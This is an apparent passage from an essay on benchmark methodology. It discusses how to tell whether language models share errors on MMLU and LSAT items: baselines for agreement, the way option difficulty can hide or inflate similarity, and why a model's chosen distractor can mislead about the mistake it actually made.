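Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much the choice of baseline matters. A simple baseline for two models with accuracies *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> is that both will be right, or both wrong, on this share of questions:

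*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)

If two models with 80% accuracy made errors independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. But if every model could answer four-fifths of the questions and none could answer the rest, the two would match on every question without having anything special in common.

Jo and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that gives each answer option its own difficulty, which accounts for how tempting each wrong answer is. Most of the excess agreement in the MMLU data disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that difficulty matters little, because Goel and colleagues tested whether models were more alike on hard questions than on easy ones, while Jo and colleagues measured how much agreement arises because questions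 and options differ in difficulty at all.

Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared unrelated because any question they all missed counted as hard. Their similarity became visible when the researchers added models from other companies. The researchers also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They conclude that the data can't establish whether the models in the MMLU set are alike or merely face the same hard questions.

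Deciding whether models use shortcuts requires knowing why an option is difficult. A distractor may attract every model because it is a good logical trap, or because it contains a word that models have learned to associate with correct answers. The statistical model does not distinguish between these causes.

### What does a wrong option reveal?

Teachers often use wrong options to diagnose mistakes. If a student chose 13 as a solution to x² + x = 156, a teacher would reasonably suspect a sign error, since 13² − 13 is 156.

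The same inference is risky for a model. Suppose it makes an arithmetic slip and gets 14, which isn't an option, so it picks 13 as the closest. If 13 is also the answer a sign error would produce, the model appears to have made a sign error when it didn't. Raman and colleagues found that the wrong option a model chooses is often misleading about its actual mistake.

This weakens the evidence from shared distractors. Two models may choose the same wrong option after making different mistakes, because there are only a few options to choose from. They may also make the same mistake and then choose different options. Comparing their free-text answers would be more informative. If both wrote 14 before seeing the options, they would be more likely to have made the same mistake.

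### Lapses or shared shortcuts?

Errors that disappear on a second attempt suggest reasoning with lapses rather than pattern-matching. The wording of the options doesn't change between attempts, so a model that relied on a cue in it should tend to make the same error again. The HyperLogic failures also suggest lapses, because the best models usually got the other sub-questions right and had no options to take cues from. Strong models show both patterns more clearly than weak ones, though the vote corrected few of QwQ-32B's errors and the count of GPT-5's slips may be inflated.

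Shared shortcuts would show up in persistent errors, especially if several models choose the same distractor and score below chance. Gemini scored below chance on the hard entailment items. However, a faulty answer key or a good logical trap would produce the same pattern, and shuffling the options can't distinguish between these explanations.

Testing models on the options alone, with the passage hidden, could help explain their errors. If they still choose the same distractor, something in the options is leading them to it. If they choose it only after reading the passage, they are more likely to be misreading the argument, or the answer key may be wrong. The test could start with the ten or so LSAT items that GPT-5 keeps missing. A model that relied on cautious wording should go wrong mainly where a distractor is more cautious than the keyed answer, and a person could check ten items for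 that in an afternoon. Ku doesn't report which items the models missed or whether they chose the same wrong options.

Errors also give only partial evidence of how a model reaches its correct answers. A shortcut that works produces no error, and the strongest models miss only 1% to 3% of LSAT items, which leaves few errors to study. If their persistent errors clustered on items with misleading cues, that would be good evidence that the same cues were helping them on other items. If the errors showed no such pattern, the models could still be using cues, but only ones that almost never mislead.
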